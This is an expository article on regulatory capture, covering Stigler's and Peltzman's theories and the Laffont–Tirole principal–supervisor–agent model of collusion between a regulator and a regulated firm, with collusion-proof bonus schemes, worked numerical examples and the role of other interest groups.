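# Regulatory capture as collusion between regulator and regulated firm: the agency-theoretic models

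## The legislature, the regulator and the firm

Regulatory capture occurs when a public agency serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. One of several economic explanations comes from agency theory, which studies people who have to rely on others who know more than they do. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, used it to describe capture as a trade. The regulator learns something about a firm that the legislature does not know, and the firm gives the regulator money or some other benefit to keep quiet about it.

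Agency theorists call the legislature the principal, the regulator the supervisor, and the firm the agent. The legislature sets the rules and pays, and the regulator gathers information for it. The firm does the work and knows more about it than the other two.

### Earlier accounts of capture

The best-known earlier account is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", contrary to the view that governments regulate to protect the public. He listed what an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and price-fixing. He expected most industries to prefer barriers to cash, because newcomers would take a share of any subsidy. Readers have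 identified the article with "regulatory capture" ever since, although it never contains the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Stigler tested his thesis on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the average rail haul was long (trucks competed mainly on short hauls), and where the roads were good. The pattern is clear for four-wheel trucks and weaker for six-wheel ones. Texas and Louisiana set a lower limit for trucks that competed with the railway. They capped the load at 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more railway stations and at 14,000 pounds for a truck that served only one.

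Stigler drew on Mancur Olson's theory of collective action to explain why a democracy tolerates such rules. Members of a small group each have more at stake in a decision than members of a large one, so the small group organises more readily. Stigler put the cost of oil import quotas at $5 billion or more a year. That was roughly $25 per person, which gave each person little reason to campaign against the quotas, while the refiners were far fewer and each gained a great deal.

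Sam Peltzman broadened the theory in 1976, after some consumer groups had become powerful. In his version, officials arbitrate between competing interests, and business does not always win. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he has since restated Stigler's thesis in a less absolute form. In this form, even rules that do good on balance, such as the American requirement that drug makers prove their products are safe, can favour large established firms, which bear the costs of compliance more easily than small ones. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket likewise puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

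These accounts explain who wants favours and who is likely to get them, but they explain much less about the official who grants them. Stigler's truck figures show that the rules matched economic interests, but not why a legislature would leave an agency free to depart from its wishes. Laffont and Tirole classify Peltzman's model as one of complete information, in which everyone knows the same things. A legislature with complete information might still favour an industry because lobbyists and voters press it to, but it could write the terms itself and punish any agency that changed them, so the agency would have nothing to sell. A regulator's discretion is therefore worth buying only if the regulator knows something the legislature cannot find out for itself.

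### What the firm knows

Suppose a legislature needs a service that only one firm can provide. Providing the service costs the firm either 8 or 10, depending on its technology, and only the firm knows which cost applies.

- If the legislature offers 8, a firm whose cost is 10 refuses, and the public goes without the service.
- If the legislature offers 10, the firm accepts in either case, and a firm whose cost is 8 keeps 2.

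Economists call that 2 an information rent, which is profit the firm keeps because the principal does not know how efficient the firm is. This situation is the simplest case of the principal-agent problem, in which the principal has to set terms for someone whose circumstances or effort it cannot see.

Laffont and Tirole count the rent as a loss to society, even though it only moves money from taxpayers to shareholders, because taxes distort what people do. Raising one unit of public money therefore costs society more than one unit, and the excess is called the shadow cost of public funds, written λ. They cite econometric estimates of λ of about 0.3 for the United States. At that value, a rent of 2 costs the public 2.6 and leaves society 0.6 worse off, even if the firm's profit counts for as much as anyone else's money.

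The legislature could instead reimburse whatever the firm's accounts show it spent, but the accounts don't show how much it needed to spend. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, a firm that could cut its cost from 8 to 7 by working harder gains nothing by doing so, because its payment falls by the same amount. Under a fixed price, it would keep the whole saving. A contract's incentive power is the share of a cost saving that the firm keeps. It is high under a fixed price, zero under full reimbursement, and somewhere in between under contracts that split the saving.

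A fixed price therefore gives the firm a full incentive to cut costs, but the legislature has to set it high enough for the high-cost firm, and the low-cost firm keeps the difference as rent. Full reimbursement removes both the rent and the incentive. A legislature that knew the firm's technology could avoid this choice by fixing the price at 8 for the low-cost firm and 10 for the high-cost firm.

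### What the regulator can sell

In Mookherjee's account (*Incentives in Hierarchies*, 2009), owners use supervisors because they lack the time or expertise to gather all the information themselves. Laffont and Tirole say the same of the United States Congress. It can dictate policy, and it can abolish an agency, cut its budget or subject it to an embarrassing investigation, but it depends on the agency for information about the firm's technology.

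The regulator in their model finds proof of the firm's true cost with some probability and otherwise finds nothing. It can still be worth its salary, and a small example in the University of Oslo's *Lecture 4 Decentralization* shows how to calculate its value. To adapt the example to the numbers used here, suppose that costs of 8 and 10 are equally likely and that, when the cost is low, the regulator can prove it half the time. The legislature then pays 8 instead of 10 one time in four. This saves 0.5 on average, so the regulator is worth hiring at any salary up to 0.5.

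The calculation assumes an honest report. If the regulator and the firm could not make secret deals, a flat salary would secure one cheaply. As Tirole (1985) observed in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a supervisor who earns the same whatever they report has no reason to lie.

Now suppose that the regulator and the firm can make secret deals. The regulator has found proof that the cost is 8. If it reports the proof, the firm's payment drops from 10 to 8. If it claims to have found nothing, the firm keeps its rent of 2. An interest group's stake is what it gains if the supervisor hides what it knows, so the firm's stake here is 2. A regulator on a flat salary loses nothing by staying silent, so almost any favour is enough to persuade it. The legislature then pays 10 for the service, plus a salary for a regulator that tells it nothing. A secret agreement in which the supervisor misreports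 in return for a payment or favour is called a side contract.

Some value is lost when one party secretly transfers it to another. A bribe exposes both sides to prosecution. An official would usually prefer cash to a dinner of the same price, and may feel discomfort at letting the public down. Laffont and Tirole represent these losses with a transfer cost, so that a benefit worth 1 to the regulator costs the firm 1 + λ_f. If λ_f is 1, a firm with a stake of 2 can give the regulator a benefit worth at most 1. The transfer cost also includes the expense of organising the group that pays, which brings Olson's point into the model. That expense is small for a single firm and may be very large for millions of consumers.

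How far the regulator can distort its report depends on whether its information is hard or soft. Hard information is evidence that its holder can hide but cannot forge, such as a set of genuine invoices. A regulator with hard information that the firm's cost is 8 can hide the evidence and claim that its search failed, but it cannot prove that the cost is 10. Soft information is knowledge that its holder cannot prove, such as an engineer's impression after a site visit, so a regulator with soft information can report anything. Laffont and Tirole assume hard information. They also assume that the firm knows what the regulator has found, which is less demanding than it sounds, because a regulator looking for a deal could show the firm its evidence.

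### Tirole's three-tier hierarchy

The model of collusion between regulator and firm grew out of Tirole's earlier work on organisations. That work covered any chain of principal, supervisor and agent, such as a manager, a foreman and a worker; a government, its defence department and a contractor; or the economics profession, a PhD adviser and a student. In each chain, the supervisor knows more about the agent than the principal does, and can cover for the agent.

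Tirole's 1985 working paper gives the example of a factory worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. The employer cannot see the faults when he pays the worker, so an engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of bad parts. The engineer can report fewer than he found but not more, since the worker could demand to see them. Without secret favours, the employer can pay the engineer a flat salary and base the worker's pay on the engineer's honest count. With secret favours, the engineer under-reports and the worker stops trying. Paying the engineer for each fault he reports does not help, because he can share the reward with the worker, who then has a reason to make more bad parts. The employer does better to dismiss the engineer. A supervisor can still be useful if the employer can observe some later result that reflects quality, because he can tie the engineer's pay to that result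 and recover part of the information.

In Tirole's 1986 version, the supervisor looks for evidence of the agent's productivity, which the agent cannot alter. Productivity is either low or high, and the supervisor either observes it or observes nothing, so there are four possible "states of nature". Wu (2010) restates them in *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies*, which disputes a later step in Tirole's mathematics but not the list itself. In the table, the agent is a firm whose cost is 10 if its productivity is low and 8 if it is high.

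| Firm's cost | What the regulator finds | Do the two gain by hiding it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Proof that the cost is 10 | No. The proof supports the payment of 10. |
| 10 | Nothing | There is nothing to hide. |
| 8 | Nothing | There is nothing to hide, and the firm keeps its rent of 2 anyway. |
| 8 | Proof that the cost is 8 | Yes. Silence preserves the rent of 2. |

In this model, collusion is a danger only when the firm is efficient and the regulator can prove it. A captured regulator therefore hides its proof rather than inventing evidence in the firm's favour. It reports that it found nothing, and the legislature cannot tell whether the search really failed.

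In Tirole's model, the supervisor makes no effort and cannot choose whether to monitor. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, relax this and let the agent pay the supervisor not to monitor, so that no evidence is produced.

Tirole also argued that visible bribes and favours are only a small part of the effects of collusion. The larger part consists of the rules that organisations adopt to prevent such deals and the losses those rules cause, which may be substantial even in an agency with no record of bribery. For example, a foreman may know that a worker has a good reason to be absent but have no authority to excuse him. A foreman with that authority could excuse workers in return for favours, so the organisation applies a fixed rule and accepts that it will be wrong in some cases.

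The claim is plausible but hard to test, because organisations have other reasons for rigid rules. Tirole himself notes that rules also protect workers from their supervisors. He called the fit between his theory and everyday bureaucracy indirect evidence, which seems about right.

### What counts as a payment

Side contracts seldom involve cash. Tirole used money in his equations for convenience but expected most real transfers to take other forms, because a principal who discovers a cash payment has proof of the deal. A favour is harder to use as evidence, since a contractor who hires a former official can say that he hired her for her talent.

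Laffont and Tirole list five ways to reward regulators. They regard monetary bribes as feasible but uncommon. They consider the prospect of later employment more pervasive, since commissioners and their staff may hope for jobs with the firms they regulate, with those firms' lawyers, or with public-interest law firms on the other side. They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that an officer who is too strict with contractors may damage his chances of a second career. This incentive can work without an explicit offer if officers can see whom the contractors hire.

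Personal relationships are another form, since officials and managers who meet constantly come to treat one another kindly. They had many chances to meet. In 1979 the American defence sector alone had 820 joint committees of government and industry, most of them closed to the public. An industry can also make life easier for an agency by not criticising the agency's management in public.

In the last form, which Laffont and Tirole particularly emphasize, the firm works through elected politicians who have influence over the agency. The firm contributes to their campaigns, while its employees, shareholders and suppliers, and the towns where it has plants, supply votes and lobbying. The politicians then press the regulator, who may never deal with the firm about the matter.

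Laffont and Tirole represent all these payments with a single monetary equivalent and a single transfer cost. This simplification keeps the model tractable, but it treats a friendship, a future salary and a senator's telephone call as interchangeable, even though a law that stops one may not affect the others. Laffont and Tirole also do not measure how often any of these payments occurs or how much it is worth to the official who receives it.

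## The Laffont–Tirole model and its collusion-proof scheme

A legislature can stop a secret deal by paying the regulator at least as much for its evidence as the firm would pay for its silence. In the earlier example, the firm's cost is 8 or 10 and its stake is 2. If λ_f is 1, the firm can offer the regulator a benefit worth at most 1, so a bonus of 1 for proof of the low cost is just enough to secure an honest report. The legislature pays the bonus one time in four, so supervision saves it 0.25 on average, compared with 0.5 if the regulator could not be bribed.

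Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, gives the general formula for this calculation, following a model Tirole published in 1992. The saving depends on bribery being wasteful. If the firm could pass value to the regulator without loss, the bonus would have to equal the whole rent, and the legislature would gain nothing by hiring a regulator.

The rent in this example is always 2, because the firm cannot change its cost. In the 1988 working paper, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 1991, Laffont and Tirole let the firm reduce its cost through effort. The rent then depends on the contract, so the legislature can reduce what the firm stands to gain from a bribe as well as outbid the firm. In *Jean Tirole* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2014), the committee that awarded Tirole the Nobel prize in economics counted the modelling of capture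 among the most significant advances in his work on regulation.

### The set-up

The firm produces a quantity q at a total cost of

C = (β − e)q

Here β describes the firm's technology and e is the effort its managers put into cutting costs. The technology is efficient (β_L) with probability ν and inefficient (β_H) otherwise, where β_L is the lower value and Δβ = β_H − β_L. Effort costs the managers ψ(e), measured in money. Each further unit of effort is harder than the one before, so ψ rises at an increasing rate.

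The legislature observes C and q, so it can work out β − e, but not β or e separately. A firm with good technology and idle managers may have the same accounts as a firm with poor technology and hard-working managers. Laffont and Tirole took this part of the model from their 1986 paper. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Baron and Myerson had earlier treated the firm's costs as given, while Sappington had allowed for hidden effort but considered only contracts in which pay is linear in cost. Laffont and Tirole dropped both restrictions.

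The legislature reimburses the firm's cost, collects the revenue from customers, and pays the firm a further sum t. The firm's rent is what remains of t after the managers' effort:

U = t − ψ(e)

The firm refuses any contract that leaves U below zero. The regulator receives an income s and refuses to work for less than s_min, so its surplus is V = s − s_min.

The regulator finds hard proof of β with probability p, whether β is low or high, and otherwise finds nothing. Laffont and Tirole take p as given and suggest thinking of it as the result of the agency's budget for investigations.

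The legislature wants to maximise the sum of everyone's surplus. Consumers get a benefit S(q) from the output and pay P(q)q for it, where P(q) is the price at which they buy q units. Taxpayers cover whatever the revenue does not, and each unit of tax costs society 1 + λ. Welfare is therefore

W = U + V + S(q) − P(q)q − (1 + λ)[s + t + C − P(q)q]

Replacing t with U + ψ(e), and s with V + s_min, gives a more useful form:

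W = S(q) + λP(q)q − (1 + λ)[s_min + C + ψ(e)] − λU − λV

The results depend on the last two terms. Society loses λ on each unit of the firm's rent, as before, and on each unit of the regulator's surplus. The legislature therefore wants to leave both the firm and the regulator with as little as it can, though it has nothing against either.

Events happen in this order:

1. The firm learns β, the regulator learns whether its search has succeeded, and the legislature learns which technologies are possible.
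2. The legislature offers contracts that tie both parties' pay to the firm's cost, its output and the regulator's report.
3. The regulator and the firm can sign a side contract.
4. The regulator reports, and the firm chooses its effort and its price.
5. The legislature makes the payments it promised, and the regulator and the firm settle any side contract.

Both parties already have their information when they sign the contract. Tirole had pointed out in 1985 that secret transfers can be harmless to the principal if the supervisor is risk-neutral. The supervisor could then pay the principal a fixed sum and keep the whole result of the agent's work, so it would gain nothing by deceiving the principal. The legislature cannot arrange this in the 1988 model, because a regulator that already knows what it has found would turn down any contract that paid it less than s_min in that situation. The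 legislature therefore cannot recover the cost of a bonus by charging for the job in advance.

### Regulation without bribes

Suppose first that λ_f is so high that the firm never offers a bribe. The legislature then pays the regulator s_min whatever it reports, and the regulator reports honestly.

If the report contains proof of β, the legislature has full information, so it leaves the firm no rent and asks for effort up to the point where ψ′(e) = q. Here ψ′(e) is the managers' disutility from one more unit of effort, and q is the resulting saving, because the extra effort lowers the cost of each of the q units of output by one. The price follows the standard Ramsey formula, in which the margin over marginal cost is larger when customers are less sensitive to price. It is above marginal cost because sales revenue replaces distorting taxes, but below the monopoly price.

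If the regulator has found nothing, the legislature has to offer terms without knowing which technology it faces. Suppose it asks an inefficient firm for effort e. It sets a cost target of β_H − e per unit and pays ψ(e), which just compensates the managers. An efficient firm could claim to be inefficient and accept the same terms. It would meet the target with effort of only e − Δβ, because its technology does the rest, and it would still receive ψ(e). It would keep the difference:

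Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

This is the efficient firm's information rent. The legislature has to leave it at least this much, or it will pretend to be inefficient.

Φ(e) rises with e. An efficient firm that imitates an inefficient one saves its managers Δβ units of effort, and this saving is worth more to them the harder they would otherwise be working. A contract that requires more effort from the inefficient firm therefore increases what the efficient firm gains by imitating it. Under full cost reimbursement, the inefficient firm makes no effort and the efficient firm gains nothing by imitating it.

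The legislature therefore asks the inefficient firm for less effort than it would under full information. A small reduction in e wastes some cheap cost savings if the firm is inefficient and lowers the rent if the firm is efficient. The two effects balance when

ψ′(e) = q − [λ/(1 + λ)] × [ν/(1 − ν)] × Φ′(e)

Under full information, the right side would equal q. The term subtracted from q is large when taxes are very distorting, efficient firms are common, or the rent rises steeply with effort. If λ were zero, rents would not reduce social welfare, and the legislature would keep effort at its full-information level.

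The efficient firm's contract keeps effort and price at their full-information levels. That firm's rent depends only on what the legislature asks of the inefficient firm, so lowering the efficient firm's effort would lose cost savings without reducing its rent.

The cut in effort is also a cut in incentive power. A firm that keeps a share b of every cost saving works until ψ′(e) = bq, so when ψ′(e) is below q, the firm keeps less than the whole saving. The inefficient firm also produces less, because its higher marginal cost raises the price.

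W_FI is expected welfare when the legislature knows β, and W_AI is expected welfare when it does not. With an honest regulator, expected welfare is pW_FI + (1 − p)W_AI, so the regulator raises expected welfare by p(W_FI − W_AI).

### Regulation with bribes

The firm can now bribe the regulator at the transfer cost λ_f. As in the three-tier hierarchy, the firm gains only by hiding proof that its cost is low. Proof that β is high leads the legislature to ask for more effort, but it compensates the managers exactly for that effort, so the firm is indifferent.

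If the regulator reports proof that β is low, the firm's rent drops from Φ(e) to zero, so the firm gains Φ(e) if the regulator conceals the proof.

Let s₁ be the regulator's pay when it proves that β is low, and s₀ its pay when it reports nothing. A regulator that hides the proof gives up s₁ − s₀, and the firm would have to spend (1 + λ_f)(s₁ − s₀) to make up the loss. The deal is not worth making if

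(1 + λ_f)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ(e)

A collusion-proof scheme is a set of rewards and rules that satisfies the coalition incentive constraint, meaning that no side contract is worth signing.

Pay above s_min is costly to society, and the legislature has no reason to offer it for an empty report or for proof that β is high. It therefore sets s₀ = s_min and makes the bonus just large enough:

s₁ = s_min + Φ(e)/(1 + λ_f)

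It pays the bonus with probability pν, when the firm is efficient and the regulator can prove it. Each unit of the bonus costs society λ, so expected welfare becomes

EW = pW_FI + (1 − p)W_AI(e) − pνλΦ(e)/(1 + λ_f)

The effort asked of the inefficient firm now determines two payments. One is the rent that an efficient firm keeps when the regulator finds nothing, and the other is the bonus that the regulator earns when it finds proof. A lower e reduces both, so the legislature cuts effort a second time:

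ψ′(e) = q − [λ/(1 + λ)] × [ν/(1 − ν)] × Φ′(e) × [1 + p/((1 − p)(1 + λ_f))]

Only the last bracket is new. It is always greater than 1, and it shrinks towards 1 as λ_f grows. It also increases with p. A legislature with a more successful regulator pays the bonus more often and uses the weak contract less often, so it makes that contract weaker still. An efficient firm that escapes detection therefore earns less when the regulator is more successful.

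### Proposition 1

Laffont and Tirole state the consequences in Proposition 1, where they compare this outcome with the one in which the firm cannot bribe the regulator.

- Collusion lowers welfare, and welfare rises with λ_f. A higher transfer cost makes the bonus cheaper and changes nothing else directly.
- The firm gets a contract with lower incentive power. The change affects only an inefficient firm about which the regulator has found nothing.
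- Output still follows the Ramsey formula, but in that same situation it is lower and the price is higher, because the firm makes less effort and its marginal cost rises.
- The regulator's pay depends on its report. It earns more than s_min for proof that β is low and s_min in every other case.
- The efficient firm earns a smaller rent.
- Effort, rent and output in the affected situation all rise with λ_f, and they approach their values without collusion as λ_f becomes very large.

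Surprisingly, the possibility of bribery lowers the efficient firm's rent. The legislature foresees the bribe, outbids it, and weakens the contract's cost-cutting incentives to make outbidding cheaper. The firm never buys the regulator's silence, and it earns less whenever the regulator finds nothing. It would be better off if it could make itself unable to bribe. The regulator gains because it earns a bonus for information it would otherwise have handed over for its ordinary salary.

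All of this depends on the legislature anticipating collusion. If it wrongly believed its regulator was incorruptible, it would pay a flat salary and keep the stronger contract. An efficient firm could then buy the regulator's silence cheaply and keep nearly all of a larger rent. Laffont and Tirole's result that power can hurt the interest group that holds it therefore applies to legislatures that understand the problem and respond to it fully.

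The prediction about contracts is also difficult to test on its own. Laffont and Tirole expect the threat of capture to push contracts towards cost reimbursement. But a legislature with a perfectly honest regulator also moves towards cost reimbursement to limit the firm's rent, so the contract looks the same in either case. A useful test would have to compare similar firms whose regulators are easier or harder to bribe.

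### Why the legislature can rule out bribes

Laffont and Tirole prove that the legislature cannot do better by tolerating some side contracts than by preventing them all. For example, it gains nothing by paying the regulator very little and letting the firm make up the difference. Economists call this result the collusion-proofness principle. It means the legislature loses nothing by considering only schemes that prevent bribes.

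The intuition comes from replacing a bribe with an official payment. Suppose a scheme leads the firm to give the regulator a benefit worth 1, which costs the firm 1 + λ_f. The legislature could instead pay the regulator 1 more and the firm 1 + λ_f less. Both would be as well off as with the bribe, and taxpayers would save λ_f.

This is not yet a proof, because the new payments might tempt the two into some other deal. Laffont and Tirole deal with that possibility by first finding a limit on welfare that no scheme can exceed, with or without bribes. They use only conditions that must hold under any scheme:

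- The firm and the regulator must each end up with at least what they could get by refusing to take part.
- An efficient firm about which the regulator has found nothing must earn at least what it would get by imitating an inefficient firm.
- A regulator and a firm that share proof of β_L must do at least as well, after transfer costs, as they would by acting as though the proof did not exist. They can always do this, because the regulator can hide the proof.

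Laffont and Tirole then maximize welfare subject to these conditions. Each unit of bribe enters the welfare function only as a waste of λ_f, which taxpayers finance, so the optimal value of every bribe is zero. The other choices are those described above, with a bonus of Φ(e)/(1 + λ_f) and the second cut in effort.

Laffont and Tirole finally show that an actual scheme can reach this limit. The regulator makes its report and the firm announces its technology. The legislature then sets the cost target, the price and the payments to both parties according to these statements. If the statements conflict, or if the firm misses its target, both parties pay a large penalty. Neither party can gain by lying, whether alone or together with the other. More complicated schemes with further announcements would not raise welfare.

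The argument requires hard information, meaning that the regulator can hide proof but cannot fabricate it. If it could fabricate proof, it would claim the bonus after every failed search. Baliga makes this point about the simpler model, where the payments no longer secure honest reports once a supervisor can assert a low cost without evidence.

Hard information also lets the legislature replace a bribe with an official payment. To do so, the legislature must be able to pay under the same circumstances as the briber, and it can because it sees the evidence. With soft information, someone who knows the truth could pay for a statement only if it is true, but the legislature cannot, because it does not know whether the statement is true. Laffont and Tirole give an example with soft information in which the legislature does better by allowing some bribes.

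The results do not depend much on when the parties sign their contracts. Laffont and Tirole also consider contracts that the firm and the regulator sign before they learn anything, assuming that both care only about their worst possible outcome. The coalition incentive constraint stays the same and the conclusions are similar. But if the regulator is much more risk-averse than the firm, the legislature may now let the firm keep some rent even after the regulator has proved that the firm is efficient. The firm then has less to lose from an honest report, so the legislature can offer the regulator a smaller bonus and expose the regulator to less risk.

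### A numerical illustration

The following numbers are invented to show the size of each step. The legislature buys one unit (q = 1). The managers' cost of effort is ψ(e) = e²/2, so ψ′(e) = e. The gap between the technologies is Δβ = 0.5. The firm is equally likely to be efficient or inefficient (ν = 0.5), and the regulator finds proof half the time (p = 0.5). The shadow cost of public funds is λ = 0.3 and the transfer cost is λ_f = 0.25. The calculation ignores the regulator's basic pay.

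Under full information, ψ′(e) = q gives an effort of 1.

For the other cases, the rent is

Φ(e) = e²/2 − (e − 0.5)²/2 = 0.5e − 0.125

Each unit of effort asked of the inefficient firm therefore adds 0.5 to the efficient firm's rent, so Φ′(e) = 0.5.

When the legislature has no proof and bribery is impossible, it cuts effort by (0.3/1.3) × (0.5/0.5) × 0.5 = 0.115, from 1 to 0.885. The rent is then 0.5 × 0.885 − 0.125 = 0.317, compared with 0.375 if effort had stayed at 1.

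When bribery is possible, the extra bracket equals 1 + 0.5/(0.5 × 1.25) = 1.8. The cut in effort grows to 0.115 × 1.8 = 0.208, so effort falls to 0.792. The rent is now 0.5 × 0.792 − 0.125 = 0.271. The firm could use this rent to give the regulator a benefit worth at most 0.271/1.25 = 0.217, so the legislature sets the bonus at that amount.

To find out what supervision is worth, compare each arrangement with full information. There are three possible losses.

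- Low effort by the inefficient firm costs (1 + λ)(1 − e)²/2 whenever it occurs.
- The efficient firm's rent costs λΦ(e) whenever the firm keeps it.
- The bonus costs 0.3 × 0.217 = 0.065 whenever the legislature pays it.

The firm is equally likely to be efficient or inefficient. Without a regulator, the expected loss from low effort is 0.5 × 1.3 × 0.115²/2 = 0.0043, and the expected loss from the rent is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.317 = 0.0476. A regulator that cannot be bribed halves both losses because it finds proof half the time. If the regulator can be bribed, these losses still arise only when it finds nothing, but their sizes are those under the weaker contract, and the legislature also pays the bonus one time in four.

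| | No regulator | Bribery impossible | Bribery possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort asked of an inefficient firm without proof | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.792 |
| Rent of an efficient firm without proof | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.271 |
| Bonus for proof that β is low | none | none | 0.217 |
| Expected loss from low effort | 0.0043 | 0.0022 | 0.0070 |
| Expected loss from the firm's rent | 0.0476 | 0.0238 | 0.0203 |
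| Expected loss from the bonus | none | none | 0.0163 |
| Total expected loss | 0.0519 | 0.0260 | 0.0436 |
| Welfare gained from supervision | – | 0.026 | 0.008 |

The threat of bribery removes about two-thirds of the regulator's value, even though no one pays a bribe. Most of the loss comes from the bonus. If the regulator's basic pay cost society between 0.008 and 0.026, the legislature would hire a regulator only if the regulator could not be bribed.

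Fixing q at 1 leaves out one part of Proposition 1. If customers could buy less, the weaker contract would reduce output and raise the price.

### Three ways to prevent the deal

The coalition incentive constraint contains a reward, a stake and a transfer cost, and the legislature can try to change each of them.

The legislature can pay the regulator for evidence. The reward has to depend on the evidence, because a higher flat salary would raise s₁ and s₀ together, leave the difference between them at zero, and do nothing to discourage the deal. In the illustration, if the legislature left the firm's contract at 0.885 and relied on a bonus alone, it would have to offer 0.254, and supervision would add 0.007 to welfare. With a flat salary, the regulator would hide every proof of a low β for some trivial favour. Supervision would still add 0.004, because the regulator would hand over proof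 that β is high, and the legislature could then ask an inefficient firm for full effort.

The legislature can also shrink the stake by weakening the firm's contract, which cuts effort a second time. In the illustration, this raises the gain from 0.007 to 0.008. The improvement is small because the legislature gives up real cost savings to get it. The weaker contract applies to inefficient firms about which the regulator has found nothing, and those firms had no rent to protect. Where the public can do without the service, closing inefficient firms removes the stake.

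Finally, it can raise the transfer cost, for example through laws on bribery and officials' later employment. The table below shows the same illustration for different values of λ_f.

| Transfer cost λ_f | Effort | Rent | Bonus | Gain from supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.769 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.792 | 0.271 | 0.217 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.827 | 0.288 | 0.144 | 0.015 |
| Too high for any bribe | 0.885 | 0.317 | 0 | 0.026 |

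Stricter rules against bribery raise the transfer cost, which lets the legislature pay the regulator a smaller bonus and give the firm a stronger contract. The efficient firm therefore gains and the regulator loses. In the model, raising the transfer cost is free, but in practice it is not. Laffont and Tirole note that limits on officials' later employment are costly when industries compete for experienced managers. They also cite the 1978 Ethics in Government Act, which aimed to restrict contacts between former senior officials and their old agencies, and quote a 1982 textbook in which K. Warren calls conflict-of-interest laws "virtually impossible to enforce" except against flagrant violations.

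The bonus needed to prevent collusion also depends on the form of the transfer cost. Laffont and Tirole mostly assume that a fixed share of every bribe is lost, but they also mention a group of n members who must each spend a fixed amount f to raise any money. Such a group can offer at most its stake minus nf. If the legislature can reduce the stake below nf, the group cannot afford a bribe, and the legislature need not pay a bonus for an honest report.

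## Other interest groups and a legislature that is not benevolent

The regulated firm is rarely the only party that cares what the regulator reports, so Laffont and Tirole let other groups bribe the regulator too. They say that a group has power if the legislature changes its rules because the group could organise. They found that money and good organisation do not guarantee this power. The regulator can only hide evidence, so a group has no reason to bribe it unless the group gains from the legislature's ignorance.

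### Pollution that rises with output

Suppose the firm's production pollutes a neighbourhood. An output of q does damage D(q) to the residents, whom Laffont and Tirole call environmentalists. For simplicity, they assume that these residents neither buy the product nor pay the taxes that support it. The environmentalists' transfer cost is λ_e.

The environmentalists care about the regulator's report only when it changes output. The legislature asks an efficient firm for the same output whether or not it sees proof that the firm is efficient. But it asks an inefficient firm for less effort when it has no proof that the firm is inefficient. This lowers output, so the environmentalists have cleaner air if that proof never reaches the legislature.

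Let q_P be the inefficient firm's output when the regulator proves its technology, and q_N its output when the regulator reports nothing. Let s₂ be the regulator's pay for proving that β is high. The legislature now faces a second coalition incentive constraint, in addition to the one for the firm:

(1 + λ_e)(s₂ − s₀) ≥ D(q_P) − D(q_N)

The regulator therefore earns a bonus for proof of high cost as well as for proof of low cost.

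In an invented example, each unit of output does damage of 1, and output is 10 after proof of high cost and 8 without it. The environmentalists' stake is then 2, and with λ_e equal to 1, the bonus has to be 1. The legislature can halve both the stake and the bonus by moving the outputs to 9.5 and 8.5. In the general model, it adds λD′(q_P)/(1 + λ_e) to the social cost of each unit produced after proof of high cost, and subtracts p/(1 − p) times λD′(q_N)/(1 + λ_e) from the cost of each unit produced without proof. Both adjustments grow as λ_e falls. If organising is easy enough, the legislature may set the two outputs equal, so that the regulator's report no longer affects pollution.

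Proposition 2 implies that better organised environmentalists make the efficient firm richer, as long as the public cannot do without its product. When q_N rises, each unit of effort saves money on more units of output, so the legislature asks the inefficient firm for more effort. The efficient firm's rent Φ(e) rises with that effort.

The firm's ability to bribe also helps the environmentalists. If the firm can bribe more cheaply, the legislature asks for less effort when it has no proof, output falls, and the environmentalists suffer less pollution. Laffont and Tirole call the two groups "objective accomplices". Both want the legislature to stay uninformed, the firm to keep its rent and the environmentalists to keep output low. Their pressures add up instead of cancelling, and the legislature has to pay for protection against both.

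### Groups that want high output

Consumers want more of the product at a lower price. Hiding proof that the firm is inefficient would reduce output, and hiding proof that it is efficient would leave output unchanged. Consumers therefore never want to pay the regulator to hide anything. Under Proposition 3, the legislature sets the same rules whether or not consumers can organise.

The regulator might try to extort money from consumers by threatening to hide proof of high cost, but the threat is not credible because the regulator would lose its bonus by carrying it out. Laffont and Tirole allow an exception for a regulator that can build a reputation for carrying out such threats at its own expense. They could not reach a general conclusion on whether organised taxpayers have influence, but if the taxpayers and the consumers are the same people, they want the truth reported and have no influence.

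Environmentalists also lose their power if the regulation concerns cleaning up pollution. Suppose output is fixed and q now measures how much pollution the firm removes, at a cost of (β − e)q. Environmentalists want a high q, just as consumers did, and a poorly informed legislature would order less of it. They therefore lose their influence even though their members and money are unchanged. Laffont and Tirole also apply the argument to welfare benefits. The rich, who pay for the benefits, gain when poor information keeps benefits low, so they have more power than the poor who receive them.

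These results concern only one channel of influence. Consumers in the model cannot vote out a legislator or uncover their own evidence. In a footnote, Laffont and Tirole accept that better organised consumers could raise welfare if they supplied information about the industry and monitored the agency.

### When the public can do without the firm

If the service is not essential, the legislature can offer terms that only an efficient firm would accept. An efficient firm then gains nothing by pretending to be inefficient, so it earns no rent and has no reason to bribe anyone. The legislature therefore does not need a regulator when there are only two possible technologies, though with more than two, a regulator could still help distinguish among the firms that stay open.

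Under this solution, the public sometimes goes without the service. In the earlier example, the firm's cost is 8 or 10 with equal probability, and the regulator can prove a low cost half the time. Suppose the legislature counts only the value of the service minus its payments, and ignore the regulator's salary. With an honest regulator who has no proof, the legislature should offer 8 rather than 10, and risk a refusal, if the service is worth less than 11. If a policy of offering 10 without proof also requires a bonus of 1 to prevent bribery, the legislature should offer 8 if the service is worth less than 11.5. The threat of bribery therefore leads it to risk a refusal in more cases.

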